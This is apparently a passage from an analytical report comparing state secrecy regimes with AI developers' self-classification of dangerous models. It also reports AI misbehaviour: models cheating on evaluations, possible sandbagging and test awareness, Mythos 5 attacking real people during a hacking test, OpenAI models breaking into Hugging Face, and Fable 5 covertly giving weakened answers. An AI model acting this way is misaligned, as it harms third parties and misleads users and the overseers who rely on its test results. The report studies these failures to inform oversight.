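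This avoids one weakness of ordinary classification, which leaves a dangerous document unprotected until an official notices it. But it over-classifies by design, since harmless information in the category remains secret until somebody releases it. It also depends on private researchers to recognise that they have produced restricted data, because officials won't know about a discovery that nobody reports.

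The main court case did not settle whether the government can classify what a private citizen works out independently. In March 1979 a federal judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb by Howard Morland, who said he had relied on unclassified sources. In September, after a newspaper published a letter with similar information, the government dropped the case before any higher court had decided the question.

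In 2001 the Energy Department classified parts of a uranium enrichment technology that an Australian company, Silex, had developed privately. This seems to be the only known case of its kind. Silex was working with American partners and wanted to bring the technology to the United States, so it had good reason to cooperate.

### Patents under secrecy orders

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 covers inventions in any field, but it usually takes effect only when an inventor applies for a patent. The patent office shows sensitive applications to defence agencies. If an agency concludes that publication would harm national security, the office must withhold the patent and order the inventor to keep the invention secret. The order lasts a year, and the agency can renew it repeatedly. An inventor who disobeys can go to prison for up to two years.

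At the end of fiscal year 2022, 6,057 secrecy orders were in force, up from 5,784 five years earlier, according to patent office figures that the Federation of American Scientists obtained. The office receives roughly 600,000 applications a year and issues only around a hundred new orders. Many of the orders cover inventions that the government paid for. These figures don't show how many orders were unnecessary or how many dangerous inventions the reviewers missed.

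An inventor can appeal to the secretary of commerce and claim compensation from the government for the damage the order causes. This right to compensation is unusual among the regimes compared here. The inventor still has to prove the damage, which must be difficult for a product that nobody has been allowed to sell.

Inventors who never apply for a patent usually avoid review. A company that already wants to keep its methods confidential may prefer not to apply, and AI developers protect many of their most valuable methods as trade secrets.

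Reviewers can also fail to notice that an invention is already public. In early 1987 the patent office, at the Army's request, imposed a secrecy order on a method of proving one's identity. The three Israeli researchers who invented it had already presented it at conferences. The government withdrew the order after protests.

### The cryptography disputes of 1978 to 1981

Until the 1970s, governments did most of the serious work on cryptography, the design and breaking of codes. Then university researchers began publishing important results, and officials at the NSA worried that foreign governments would use them.

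In April 1978, at the NSA's request, the patent office issued secrecy orders on two privately developed inventions. One was a cipher device by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee. The other was a voice scrambler that Carl Nicolai and his partners in Seattle hoped to sell to the public. Davida's university protested, Nicolai took his complaint to the press, and the government withdrew both orders that year.

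The withdrawals suggest the orders were over-classifications, but no independent body reviewed the evidence. The NSA may instead have decided that secrecy was no longer worth the publicity. Inventors who kept quiet about similar orders would have had less chance of a quick reversal, so these two cases can't show how often the agency made such mistakes.

Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, then looked for a less coercive arrangement. In 1981 a study group set up by the American Council on Education proposed that researchers voluntarily send papers to the NSA before publication. The agency could ask for changes, and an advisory committee would consider disputes, but the researcher would make the final decision. Davida, a member of the group, dissented, opposing even voluntary restraints on private cryptography research.

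Some researchers did submit papers to the NSA for review, a practice that faded during the 1980s. The agency seems to have objected to few of the papers, but this is weak evidence that cryptography research was harmless, because researchers who expected objections had the least reason to submit.

Secrecy had also failed to prevent others from making the same discoveries. In the early 1970s, British intelligence researchers worked out the principles of public-key cryptography, which lets strangers communicate securely without first sharing a secret key, and kept them secret. American academics independently discovered and published the same ideas a few years later.

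### The weaknesses that AI found in 2026

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers. They had promptly told the government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". They restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

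The companies, though private, did much of what a classification official would do. Executive Order 13526 would not normally cover their findings, because the government neither owned nor commissioned the research. The government can classify its own analysis and the results of the NSA's classified tests of AI models. Patent secrecy would usually require a patent application, and the nuclear law covers a different subject. Export controls might limit whom the companies could tell abroad, but the arrangement seems to have depended mainly on cooperation, as the 1981 scheme did.

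The *New York Times* reported in early December that the NSA had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The reported request goes further than withholding results. The joint statement did not mention a pause and defended testing models for these abilities because early discoveries give defenders time to act.

Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who won the Turing Award, objected to slowing the research. Cryptographers learn to trust a system by repeatedly trying to break it, and *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that such tests make cryptography stronger. Anthropic and OpenAI cited her point that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. But she also favoured careful disclosure, so her view is compatible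 with keeping an attack secret while defenders replace the vulnerable systems.

The value of a pause therefore depends largely on how soon others would find the weaknesses. Two companies found weaknesses separately, which suggests that others could too, though it is unclear from the statement whether they found the same ones. Both companies plan to move their systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027. If an adversary is likely to succeed before most organisations have switched, a pause mainly deprives defenders of information, but if adversaries are years behind, it could reduce the risk of a leak with little harm to defenders.

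Secrecy also made the warnings hard to interpret. According to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), the NSA called on December 2 for an immediate speed-up of encryption upgrades, citing private disclosures from AI companies. The same day, the NSA and two other government offices said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Even cybersecurity experts struggled to judge how serious the problem was, and cryptocurrency prices plunged.

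Two days before those announcements, Anthropic had disclosed a different finding, a theoretical attack on the newer standards. Independent cryptographers said it was not practical. Outsiders couldn't assess the secret weaknesses, so they couldn't tell whether the companies and the government were withholding too much or too little.

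## How AI developers classify their own models

AI developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind write the thresholds for classifying their own models, choose the tests, interpret the results and decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. American officials, by contrast, classify state secrets and write the lists that exporters must check. Some laws now require large AI developers to publish their classification policies, but the companies still choose most of what goes into them.

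### From test results to a decision

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, staff experts assess the dangers and draft a Risk Report every three to six months. They collect criticism from colleagues and usually from trusted outsiders. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or release can go ahead. They send the report and the internal criticism to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, part of the company's governance structure. The report needs approval from the board and the trust only when a major part of its reasoning is that Anthropic's models add little to the danger other developers already create (a marginal risk argument).

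At least 200 employees see the unredacted report. Employees who think the company has broken the policy can complain anonymously, and if the complaint concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer, a board member must be able to receive it. But an employee who thinks the executives interpreted a threshold too leniently isn't reporting a breach, and can only offer feedback.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two threshold levels, High and Critical. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, oversees the framework and recommends safeguards. Senior management accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees management's decisions.

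Google DeepMind uses early-warning tests to detect when a model is approaching one of its "critical capability levels". According to ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, an internal governance body must approve a safety case (a documented argument that the risk is acceptable) before the company releases a model broadly. In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, frontierrisk calls the governance section thin and criticizes the framework for still relying on internal judgement.

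| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the thresholds | The company, with board approval | The company | The company |
| What warns of them | Capability tests, staff opinion and the pace of research | Separate tests for High and Critical | Early-warning tests |
| Who interprets the results | Staff experts | Safety Advisory Group | Staff |
| Who signs | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Senior management | Internal governance body |
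| Who can object | Staff, the board and the trust | Board committee | No outside body with a veto |
| What follows | Planned safeguards, with delay promised only in some competitive situations | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development too | A safety case before broad release |

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* defines catastrophic outcomes in cybersecurity, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control, and derives its thresholds from those outcomes rather than from a model's abilities. An earlier version set its high and moderate thresholds by how much a model would help someone carry out a particular threat scenario. This avoids classifying a model as dangerous just because it is brilliant at chemistry, but it depends on Meta's staff imagining the right scenarios. A threshold based on ability could catch a model that makes an attack possible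 by a route nobody had thought of.

### The words of three thresholds

The table gives three thresholds in the companies' own words, split into phrases. The biological and AI research thresholds are Anthropic's. The cyber threshold is the Critical level in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A zero-day exploit is an attack on a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about.

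| Threshold | Wording, in order | What somebody has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Biological | "AI systems with the ability to significantly help individuals or groups" | How much help is significant |
| | "with basic technical backgrounds (e.g., undergraduate STEM degrees)" | Which people to recruit for a trial |
| | "create/obtain and deploy chemical and/or biological weapons" | Whether help with one step is enough |
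| | "with serious potential for catastrophic damages" | How much harm, and how likely |
| Cyber | "identify and develop functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" | Whether a few severe exploits are enough |
| | "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention" | How many is "many", and what counts as hardened |
| | "or can devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks" | What makes a strategy novel |
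| | "against hardened targets given only a high level desired goal" | How vague the instruction must be |
| AI research | "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" | Whether a few remaining human tasks matter |
| | "at competitive costs (i.e., within a factor of 5)" | Very little, since this is a number |
| | "or (2) there is 'dramatic acceleration' of the pace of AI progress" | How to measure progress |
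| | "for reasons that likely relate to the automation of AI R&D" | How much of the speed-up is due to AI |

Suppose Heron, the invented model, raises a biology student's chance of making a weapon from 1 to 2 percent. Reviewers who read the threshold correctly could still disagree about whether this increase is significant, because the chance has doubled but 98 percent of attempts would still fail.

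Whether a model counts as dangerous also depends on what the developer compares it with. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, from ailabwatch, quotes OpenAI's High threshold for biology, which a model meets if it gives beginners "meaningful counterfactual assistance" compared with the tools available in 2021. If a beginner's chance of success is 1 percent with those tools, and three successive models raise it to 2, 4 and then 8 percent, the third model only doubles the chance from the second but makes success eight times as likely as with the 2021 tools. A developer that compared each model only with the previous one might never find a significant increase.

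Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi finds this odd, although he understands the argument that cyberattacks alone aren't catastrophic enough to warrant one.

### Ruling a danger out and proving it

Showing that a model is below a threshold takes different evidence from showing that it is above it. Suppose trained biologists answer 60 percent of a set of questions about growing viruses, and a model answers 20 percent. If the testers gave the model tools, time and many attempts, its low score is good evidence that it couldn't guide a student through the work.

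Suppose Heron answers 85 percent. The testers can no longer rule out the danger, but they haven't shown that a student could grow a virus with Heron's help, because laboratory work also takes materials, practice and manual skill. To show that, they would have to run a slow and expensive trial in which beginners try to grow a harmless substitute. Testers can therefore use written tests to clear a weak model much more easily than to prove that a strong one is dangerous.

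When the evidence doesn't settle whether a model is dangerous, its label depends on who has the burden of proof. In October 2024 Anthropic stopped relying on tests it had specified in advance and began to require an affirmative case that a model was far enough below each threshold. It also dropped its fixed sixfold safety margin because it thought the science of testing was too immature to determine how large the margin should be. Under a rule like this, a developer that is in doubt designates the model as dangerous. That is sensible if wrongly clearing a dangerous model does far more harm than wrongly designating a safe one.

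For AI research, the burden of proof now seems to be reversed, because Anthropic considers that threshold met only if it determines that one of the two conditions in the table holds.

### Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent

On May 22, 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its third AI Safety Level, known as ASL-3, as a precaution. The company could no longer clearly rule out that its model had crossed its threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, as it had for every earlier model, though it had not concluded that Claude Opus 4 had done so. In one of its trials, participants who planned how to acquire a biological weapon with the model's help scored about 2.5 times as high as those who had only the internet.

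With the designation, Anthropic added filters against weapons-related requests and strengthened protection for the model's weights, but it still released the model. Anthropic also concluded that the model did not meet a higher threshold for autonomy, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, later saw the internal evidence behind that decision.

Eight days before the release, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) dropped the requirement that ASL-3 security withstand attacks by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic reasoned that the biological danger came mainly from large numbers of users getting past the filters, and that few employees were capable of stealing the model. This reasoning may well be right, but the change also made the standard easier to meet just before the company had to meet it.

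OpenAI did something similar that July with ChatGPT agent, which lets a model browse the web and use other tools. It treated the product as High in biology and chemistry, while acknowledging that it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a beginner cause severe biological harm. In June, as its models approached the High threshold, OpenAI had described the safeguards it was strengthening in preparation.

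Anthropic and OpenAI each classified a model as dangerous without confirming that it was, then released it with extra safeguards, so the precaution restricted them less than a ban would have. OpenAI presented its decision as caution, but Anthropic's policy required the company to make a case that its model was below the threshold, and it no longer could.

### Astra

A precautionary label can burden a developer far more when its safeguards apply during development. On August 7, 2026, after a few days of tests, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. At the Critical level, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards even if the developer does not plan to release the model.

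OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet its new security requirements. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that a significant number of training and testing jobs were still paused on August 18, and that the company was moving safety research to secure systems first. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring added about 20 percent to the computing needed to run the monitored models. It had also paused one kind of training on models meant for release, for two weeks, and its largest planned run was on hold.

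Astra was only part of the reason for these delays. During testing, another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that nobody was monitoring that model because, according to OpenAI's chief scientist, the company had underestimated what it could do.

On September 1, after more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the model met the Critical threshold, the first to do so. Until then OpenAI had only suspected this, and the purely precautionary stage had lasted 25 days. By contrast, NIH's suspension of research grants had lasted well over a year without final decisions.

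### A designation without a model

In November 2026 Anthropic decided that it had met its AI research threshold, without saying that any existing model had. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, traces the change through the company's securities filings. In an amended prospectus, Anthropic had warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 9, it published its assessment that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though it was uncertain about this. The next day, in another amendment, it announced that the company had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of ...".

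The two statements are compatible because the "dramatic acceleration" condition concerns the pace of progress across models, and it is met if Anthropic expects that pace to double. This lets the company act before the evidence is complete, since test scores show that research has sped up only after the research behind them is finished.

It is less clear which of the policy's consequences apply. At this threshold, the policy calls for ambitious security research, logs of all critical AI development, and AI systems that search those logs for suspicious behaviour by people or models. Anthropic has said it is evaluating the implications. But a full outside review is compulsory only if the trust asks for one or after Anthropic concludes that a model crosses the threshold and is therefore "highly capable" in the policy's terms. If only future models are expected to cross the threshold, the company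 could argue that no review is due yet.

### Thresholds that moved

Since 2023 the developers have removed some thresholds and rewritten others. In October 2024 Anthropic downgraded one threshold, for models that can copy themselves and survive on their own, to a checkpoint. Reaching a checkpoint leads to more testing but doesn't automatically trigger safeguards. The company had decided that these abilities, at the level it first described, didn't need ASL-3 protection.

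OpenAI removed persuasion as a category from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, saying that the dangers of persuasion didn't fit its definition of severe harm. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi agreed that society has to deal with many aspects of persuasion but didn't think this excused OpenAI from dealing with it. The old Critical level described a model that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief that goes against their natural interest. That ability alone would no longer cross any of OpenAI's thresholds.

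Anthropic has had the most trouble with its threshold for AI research, which it added in October 2024, split in two in March 2025, and revised again in February, April and July 2026. The July version defines a doubling of the rate of progress as two years' worth of normal progress in one year. If models normally improve ninefold a year, they would have to improve 81-fold in one year to meet that definition.

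The July revision also settled the hard case in which AI only keeps progress from slowing. If progress would have slowed to threefold a year without AI's help, but AI keeps it at ninefold, then AI has doubled the rate of progress, because two years at threefold make ninefold. Anthropic doesn't count this as crossing the threshold, since progress must also be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate it saw before AI contributed significantly. It reasons that a steady trend is a weaker sign of runaway acceleration, which the threshold is meant to detect. The definition is reasonable, but it means AI could account for half the progress without crossing the threshold.

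Google DeepMind sharpened its definitions in September 2025 to identify the threats that need the strictest handling (Google DeepMind, 2025). In April 2026 it added "tracked capability levels" in certain domains and merged its categories for misalignment and AI research. Meta replaced an earlier framework the same month. *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (Meta, 2026) explains that the company wanted its protections to keep pace with its models.

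Anthropic originally promised to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The largest change to its policy came in February 2026, when it dropped that unconditional promise. It argued that if a careful developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. It acknowledged that this had not yet happened.

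Anthropic now promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has clear evidence that it is ahead and that no competitor is close to having a highly capable model. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can argue convincingly that the risk is contained, and Anthropic's own safeguards are weaker than theirs.

Suppose Anthropic has three close rivals, of which two have strong safeguards and one reveals nothing. Neither of Anthropic's promises applies, because it isn't clearly ahead and it lacks strong evidence about one of them. A secretive rival therefore weakens Anthropic's commitments as much as a careless one does. Anthropic says that it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, and concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

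In April 2025, OpenAI said it may "adjust" its safety requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without similar protections (*OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI*, 2025). According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. This clause applies only after a rival's release, whereas Anthropic changed its commitment in anticipation of one. Neither company lets a rival's conduct change how it classifies its own models.

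In August 2026 OpenAI announced it would revise its framework again, because models had become risky to train and test as well as to release. In November, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) still grouped its tests under the framework's High and Critical levels.

### What outside testers may do

Outside testers can examine a model or the developer's reasoning, usually with the developer's permission. Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have tested unreleased models, mainly under voluntary agreements. Their findings are normally advisory, although the Commerce Department has other powers, which it used against Anthropic in June 2026.

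Developers also publish some of the results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has separate sections on the UK institute's tests of alignment and of how easily people can monitor the model. Apollo Research, a private evaluator, also contributed alignment tests. A good result on these tests wouldn't put a model below the cyber threshold, which is based on what the model can do.

METR has had unusually deep access to Anthropic's reasoning. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined the company's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR found that the company had relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff and had not adequately supported its conclusion in the report. The policy did not oblige Anthropic to change its decision.

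Anthropic shared a private version of its August report and extensive other data with METR for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on November 5, 2026. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the AI research threshold. Five days later, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, though it had warned before the review that this might be imminent.

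Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's review, but METR could disclose the removals and whether its findings depended on the missing material. According to Zinner, the redactions covered forecasts for future models, so readers can't check the kind of evidence the November decision was based on.

The timetable also limits a reviewer's influence. Under Anthropic's policy, a reviewer in the full process receives the report within a week of the board receiving it and has 30 days to comment. By then the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have normally made their decision. Anthropic says it is working towards having reviewers finish before the board and the trust consider the report, but the two executives would still have approved it by then.

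## How reliable developers' classifications have been

Nobody knows how often AI developers misclassify their own models. Calculating an error rate would require better evidence of each model's true danger than the developer had, and nobody has collected it. The available evidence is indirect and comes mostly from outside reviews of particular decisions, known weaknesses in the tests, and disputes over whether developers followed their own rules. There is even less evidence about developers needlessly restricting safe models and harmless requests.

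### What outside reviewers found

Outside reviewers have tended to agree with developers' conclusions but doubt the evidence for them. METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but faulted the company's evidence on automated research. METR would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in Anthropic's report. Evidence that emerged after the model's release persuaded it, including its own evaluations and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer in its small staff survey as a "no". The company's conclusion was probably right, but its process hadn't established that, and a process this weak could give the wrong answer for a more capable model.

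*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* reaches a similar verdict on chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic had decided that the model couldn't replace the rare specialists needed to develop a new weapon. The reviewers, who had only public evidence, thought this was probably correct. But the decision depended heavily on the opinions of perhaps fewer than ten experts, only three of whom gave feedback on chemical weapons. Anthropic had let third parties examine a near-final version for other dangers, but disclosed no outside assessment of chemical and biological risk. According to Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026), it also gave the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) no access to the model before release. A few days later, Anthropic's chief executive committed the company to embedded outside evaluators.

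The clearest disagreement is over whether Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's AI research threshold. In November 2026, METR thought it plausible that they had. METR describes this as an early warning threshold, which a model can cross while the risk is still low. None of the other reviews comes as close to identifying an under-classification.

Reviewers can't easily correct for facts that the developer leaves out. METR staff reviewed another section of the same Anthropic report, on misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals their developers didn't intend). *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes this work as relatively lightweight and based solely on the company's internal report. Anthropic could veto publication, though it removed nothing. The company also shared other materials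 for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which found the evidence generally clear but some of it in need of more analysis. A reviewer who sees only the developer's report can spot a bad argument but may miss a false or missing fact, like the officials who believed FLIR about its thermal cameras.

All of these reviews concern Anthropic, so they reveal little about other developers. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) also covered Google, Meta and OpenAI, but it examined the risk from AI agents that the companies use internally.

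Preparing for an outside review can also uncover mistakes. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 test transcripts, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude had broken into real computer systems during hacking tests. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR's review, the company found a set that its search had missed, which revealed a fourth incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a wider search of 481 million transcripts that found nothing else as serious. The first search shows that a developer can overlook important evidence in its own records, although the incidents weren't classification errors.

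### Why a test score can be too low

Testers may fail to get a model's best performance, a problem known as weak elicitation. This problem kept the fictional model Heron out of the dangerous category.

The reviewers of Mythos 5.1 suspected that a task on modelling and designing RNA sequences had not drawn out the model's full ability. People had two to three hours. The model had two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and one million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. The reviewers priced the tokens at $50 and a scientist's time at $150 to $250 an hour, and estimated that the people had 2 to 10 times the model's resources. They recommended that Anthropic increase the model's budget or publish how its score changes with more computing. If the score stopped rising as the budget grew, a low score would probably not be due to the budget.

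A test can also be too easy to show whether one model is far more capable than another, as when both score 98 percent. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on tasks of different lengths. METR estimated that the model could complete half of the tasks that take people at least 16 hours, with a plausible range of 8.5 to 55 hours.

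Biological tests are especially likely to become too easy for new models, because many of them are fixed sets of questions that computers mark. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that such sets made up about 40 percent of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50 percent of OpenAI's and 80 percent of Google DeepMind's. Once models can answer nearly all the questions, developers have to write harder ones or rely on small groups of experts, as Anthropic did for Mythos 5.1. An easy test needn't lead a developer to classify a model as less dangerous than it is, though, if the developer has to show that the model is safe.

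Refusals also make a model's abilities hard to measure, because a model that refuses a question may still be able to answer it. Martino Lena notes that OpenAI counted refusals as successes when it tested the abilities of GPT-6 Astra. If a model gets 50 of 100 questions right, gets 20 wrong and refuses 30, it scores 50 percent when refusals count as failures and 80 percent when they count as successes. OpenAI's method is more likely to overestimate a model's abilities, which is sensible if missing a dangerous ability is the worse error.

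Scores can also be too high because a model that exploits a flaw in a task may appear to have an ability it lacks. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. Testers who correct for weak elicitation but not for cheating will therefore classify some models too high.

### What test awareness implies

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings, states that in one test a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases.

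An alignment evaluation tests how a model chooses to behave, for example whether it sabotages a task when it has the chance. If the model suspects a test, its good behaviour is weaker evidence of how it would act elsewhere. But the 96 percent comes from a single test, and it doesn't show that the model was sure it was being evaluated or that its suspicion changed its behaviour.

The finding implies even less about capability tests. A list of virology questions is obviously a test, but recognizing a test lowers a model's score only if the model deliberately underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging. The 96 percent figure is therefore not evidence that Mythos 5.2's capability scores were too low. It does mean testers can't rely on the model not noticing a test, so they need other evidence that it isn't sandbagging.

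Anthropic has published more direct evidence about behaviour, which the blogger cheema (2026) describes in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. Investigators auditing Mythos 5.2 examined the model's internal states as well as its answers. In 43 percent of the transcripts, they found signs that test awareness had shaped a concrete choice, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. cheema complains that Anthropic says little or nothing about how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction.

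A model that thinks it is being tested doesn't always behave better. During one of AISI's hacking tests in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the test in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model reasons that the situation is simulated.

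One response to these uncertainties is to require a wider safety margin. Apollo Research (2026) explains that the European Union's Code of Practice for AI developers calls for safety margins and for test methods that minimise sandbagging. But developers can't tell how large the margin should be without estimating how much a model's awareness of being tested changes its results. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic lists as a limitation of its assessment that such awareness may be more common than the company believes.

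### Disputes over missing safeguards

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and treated it as reaching the High threshold in cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex*, the company had no definitive evidence that it did but couldn't rule it out. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, then alleged that OpenAI had released the model without safeguards its own Preparedness Framework required. These safeguards are meant to stop a model from acting deceptively, hiding its abilities or sabotaging safety research.

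*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the extra safeguards applied only if a model combined high cyber ability with "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI said its tests and internal experts had not found this in GPT-5.3-Codex. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report released with the model. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, had read the documents and didn't find them ambiguous.

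OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. It did not treat this uncertainty as an obstacle to release, although it treated its uncertainty about hacking as a reason for caution. If it had been as cautious about autonomy, it would have added the disputed safeguards. California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, so a proven violation could lead to fines. The state attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating, and OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied.

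A second dispute, in July, concerned the classification itself. Two OpenAI models had taken part in the Hugging Face break-in: GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released and classified as High, and an unreleased model. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...*, quotes several experts who said the models appeared to meet the Critical threshold. OpenAI had promised to halt further development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards.

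Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, thought that on a plain reading the models had crossed the threshold, but he identified OpenAI's best defence. The threshold refers to exploits "of all severity levels", and the models might not have shown the most severe kind, such as one that gives an attacker control of a computer's operating system. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's question about the threshold but promised a technical report. In September it described Astra, a different model, as the first to reach Critical, so it apparently placed the July models lower. If the critics are right, OpenAI under-classified at least one model, and the mistake became known only after an attack on another company.

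A developer can also classify a model correctly and still fail to apply the safeguards. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on the platforms where outside contractors rate and test its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that about 50,000 people had access to these platforms. A setting meant for internal use had switched off the filters and the logs that would have revealed the problem.

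Anthropic later used another Claude model to search the conversations, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate safety testing. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. The company still raised its assessment of the risk in February from very low to low, and said the discovery made other unknown problems more likely. Outside reviewers of the February report would have struggled to find this mistake, because the report did not cover the contractor platforms.

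### Did thresholds move just before models crossed them?

In May 2026 Anthropic rewrote its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. According to The Next Web, the old version covered AI that could "significantly help" the relevant groups, and the new one covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. In its August report, Anthropic acknowledged that its models may significantly help such groups but concluded that the models did not meet the new threshold. Under the old wording, it might have had to conclude that the models met the threshold.

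The new threshold may be better. A model that saves an expert a week of reading gives significant help, but one that replaces a specialist the group couldn't recruit removes a more serious obstacle. But Anthropic made the change itself and benefited from it. It could have reduced suspicion by publishing each model's classification under both versions for a year. The change also resembles one from May 2025, when Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard eight days before it had to meet that standard.

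The history of the AI research threshold is more favourable to Anthropic. *Section 2: RSP Evaluations*, an online summary of Mythos Preview's system card (the safety document published with a model), describes an index of AI capabilities. Progress on the index had sped up by a factor of 1.86 to 4.28, depending on the start date chosen for the change. Anthropic concluded that AI had not caused the acceleration, because it could trace the gains to human research and early claims of large contributions by AI had not held up when it investigated them. The company revised the threshold again in July but announced in November that it had met the new version, so if it was trying to avoid the label, the revision delayed it by only a few months.

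### Safe work that developers restricted

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote fairly convincing text, but withheld the full version because people might use it to mass-produce deceptive material. It released larger versions in stages and the full model that November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. A precaution can be worthwhile even if the danger never appears, so the harmless outcome is weak evidence that the decision was wrong, although people often cite GPT-2 as a false alarm. OpenAI also had no published capability threshold at the time that it could have misapplied.

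Developers now more often release a model and filter its use. This makes over-classification harder to see, because the model is available but some harmless requests fail. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it sent flagged requests about biology or cybersecurity to a less powerful model and notified users. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the company expected the filters to block some benign requests at first. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had recently joined Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy".

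Under a third restriction, on advanced AI development, Fable 5 gave deliberately weakened answers without telling the user. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic employee, complained that this would hinder scientists who develop AI for research on cancer and Alzheimer's disease. Anthropic apologised within about a day and said it would make the restriction visible. Besides damaging trust, a hidden restriction prevents people from reporting mistakes, because they may think the model is just bad at the task.

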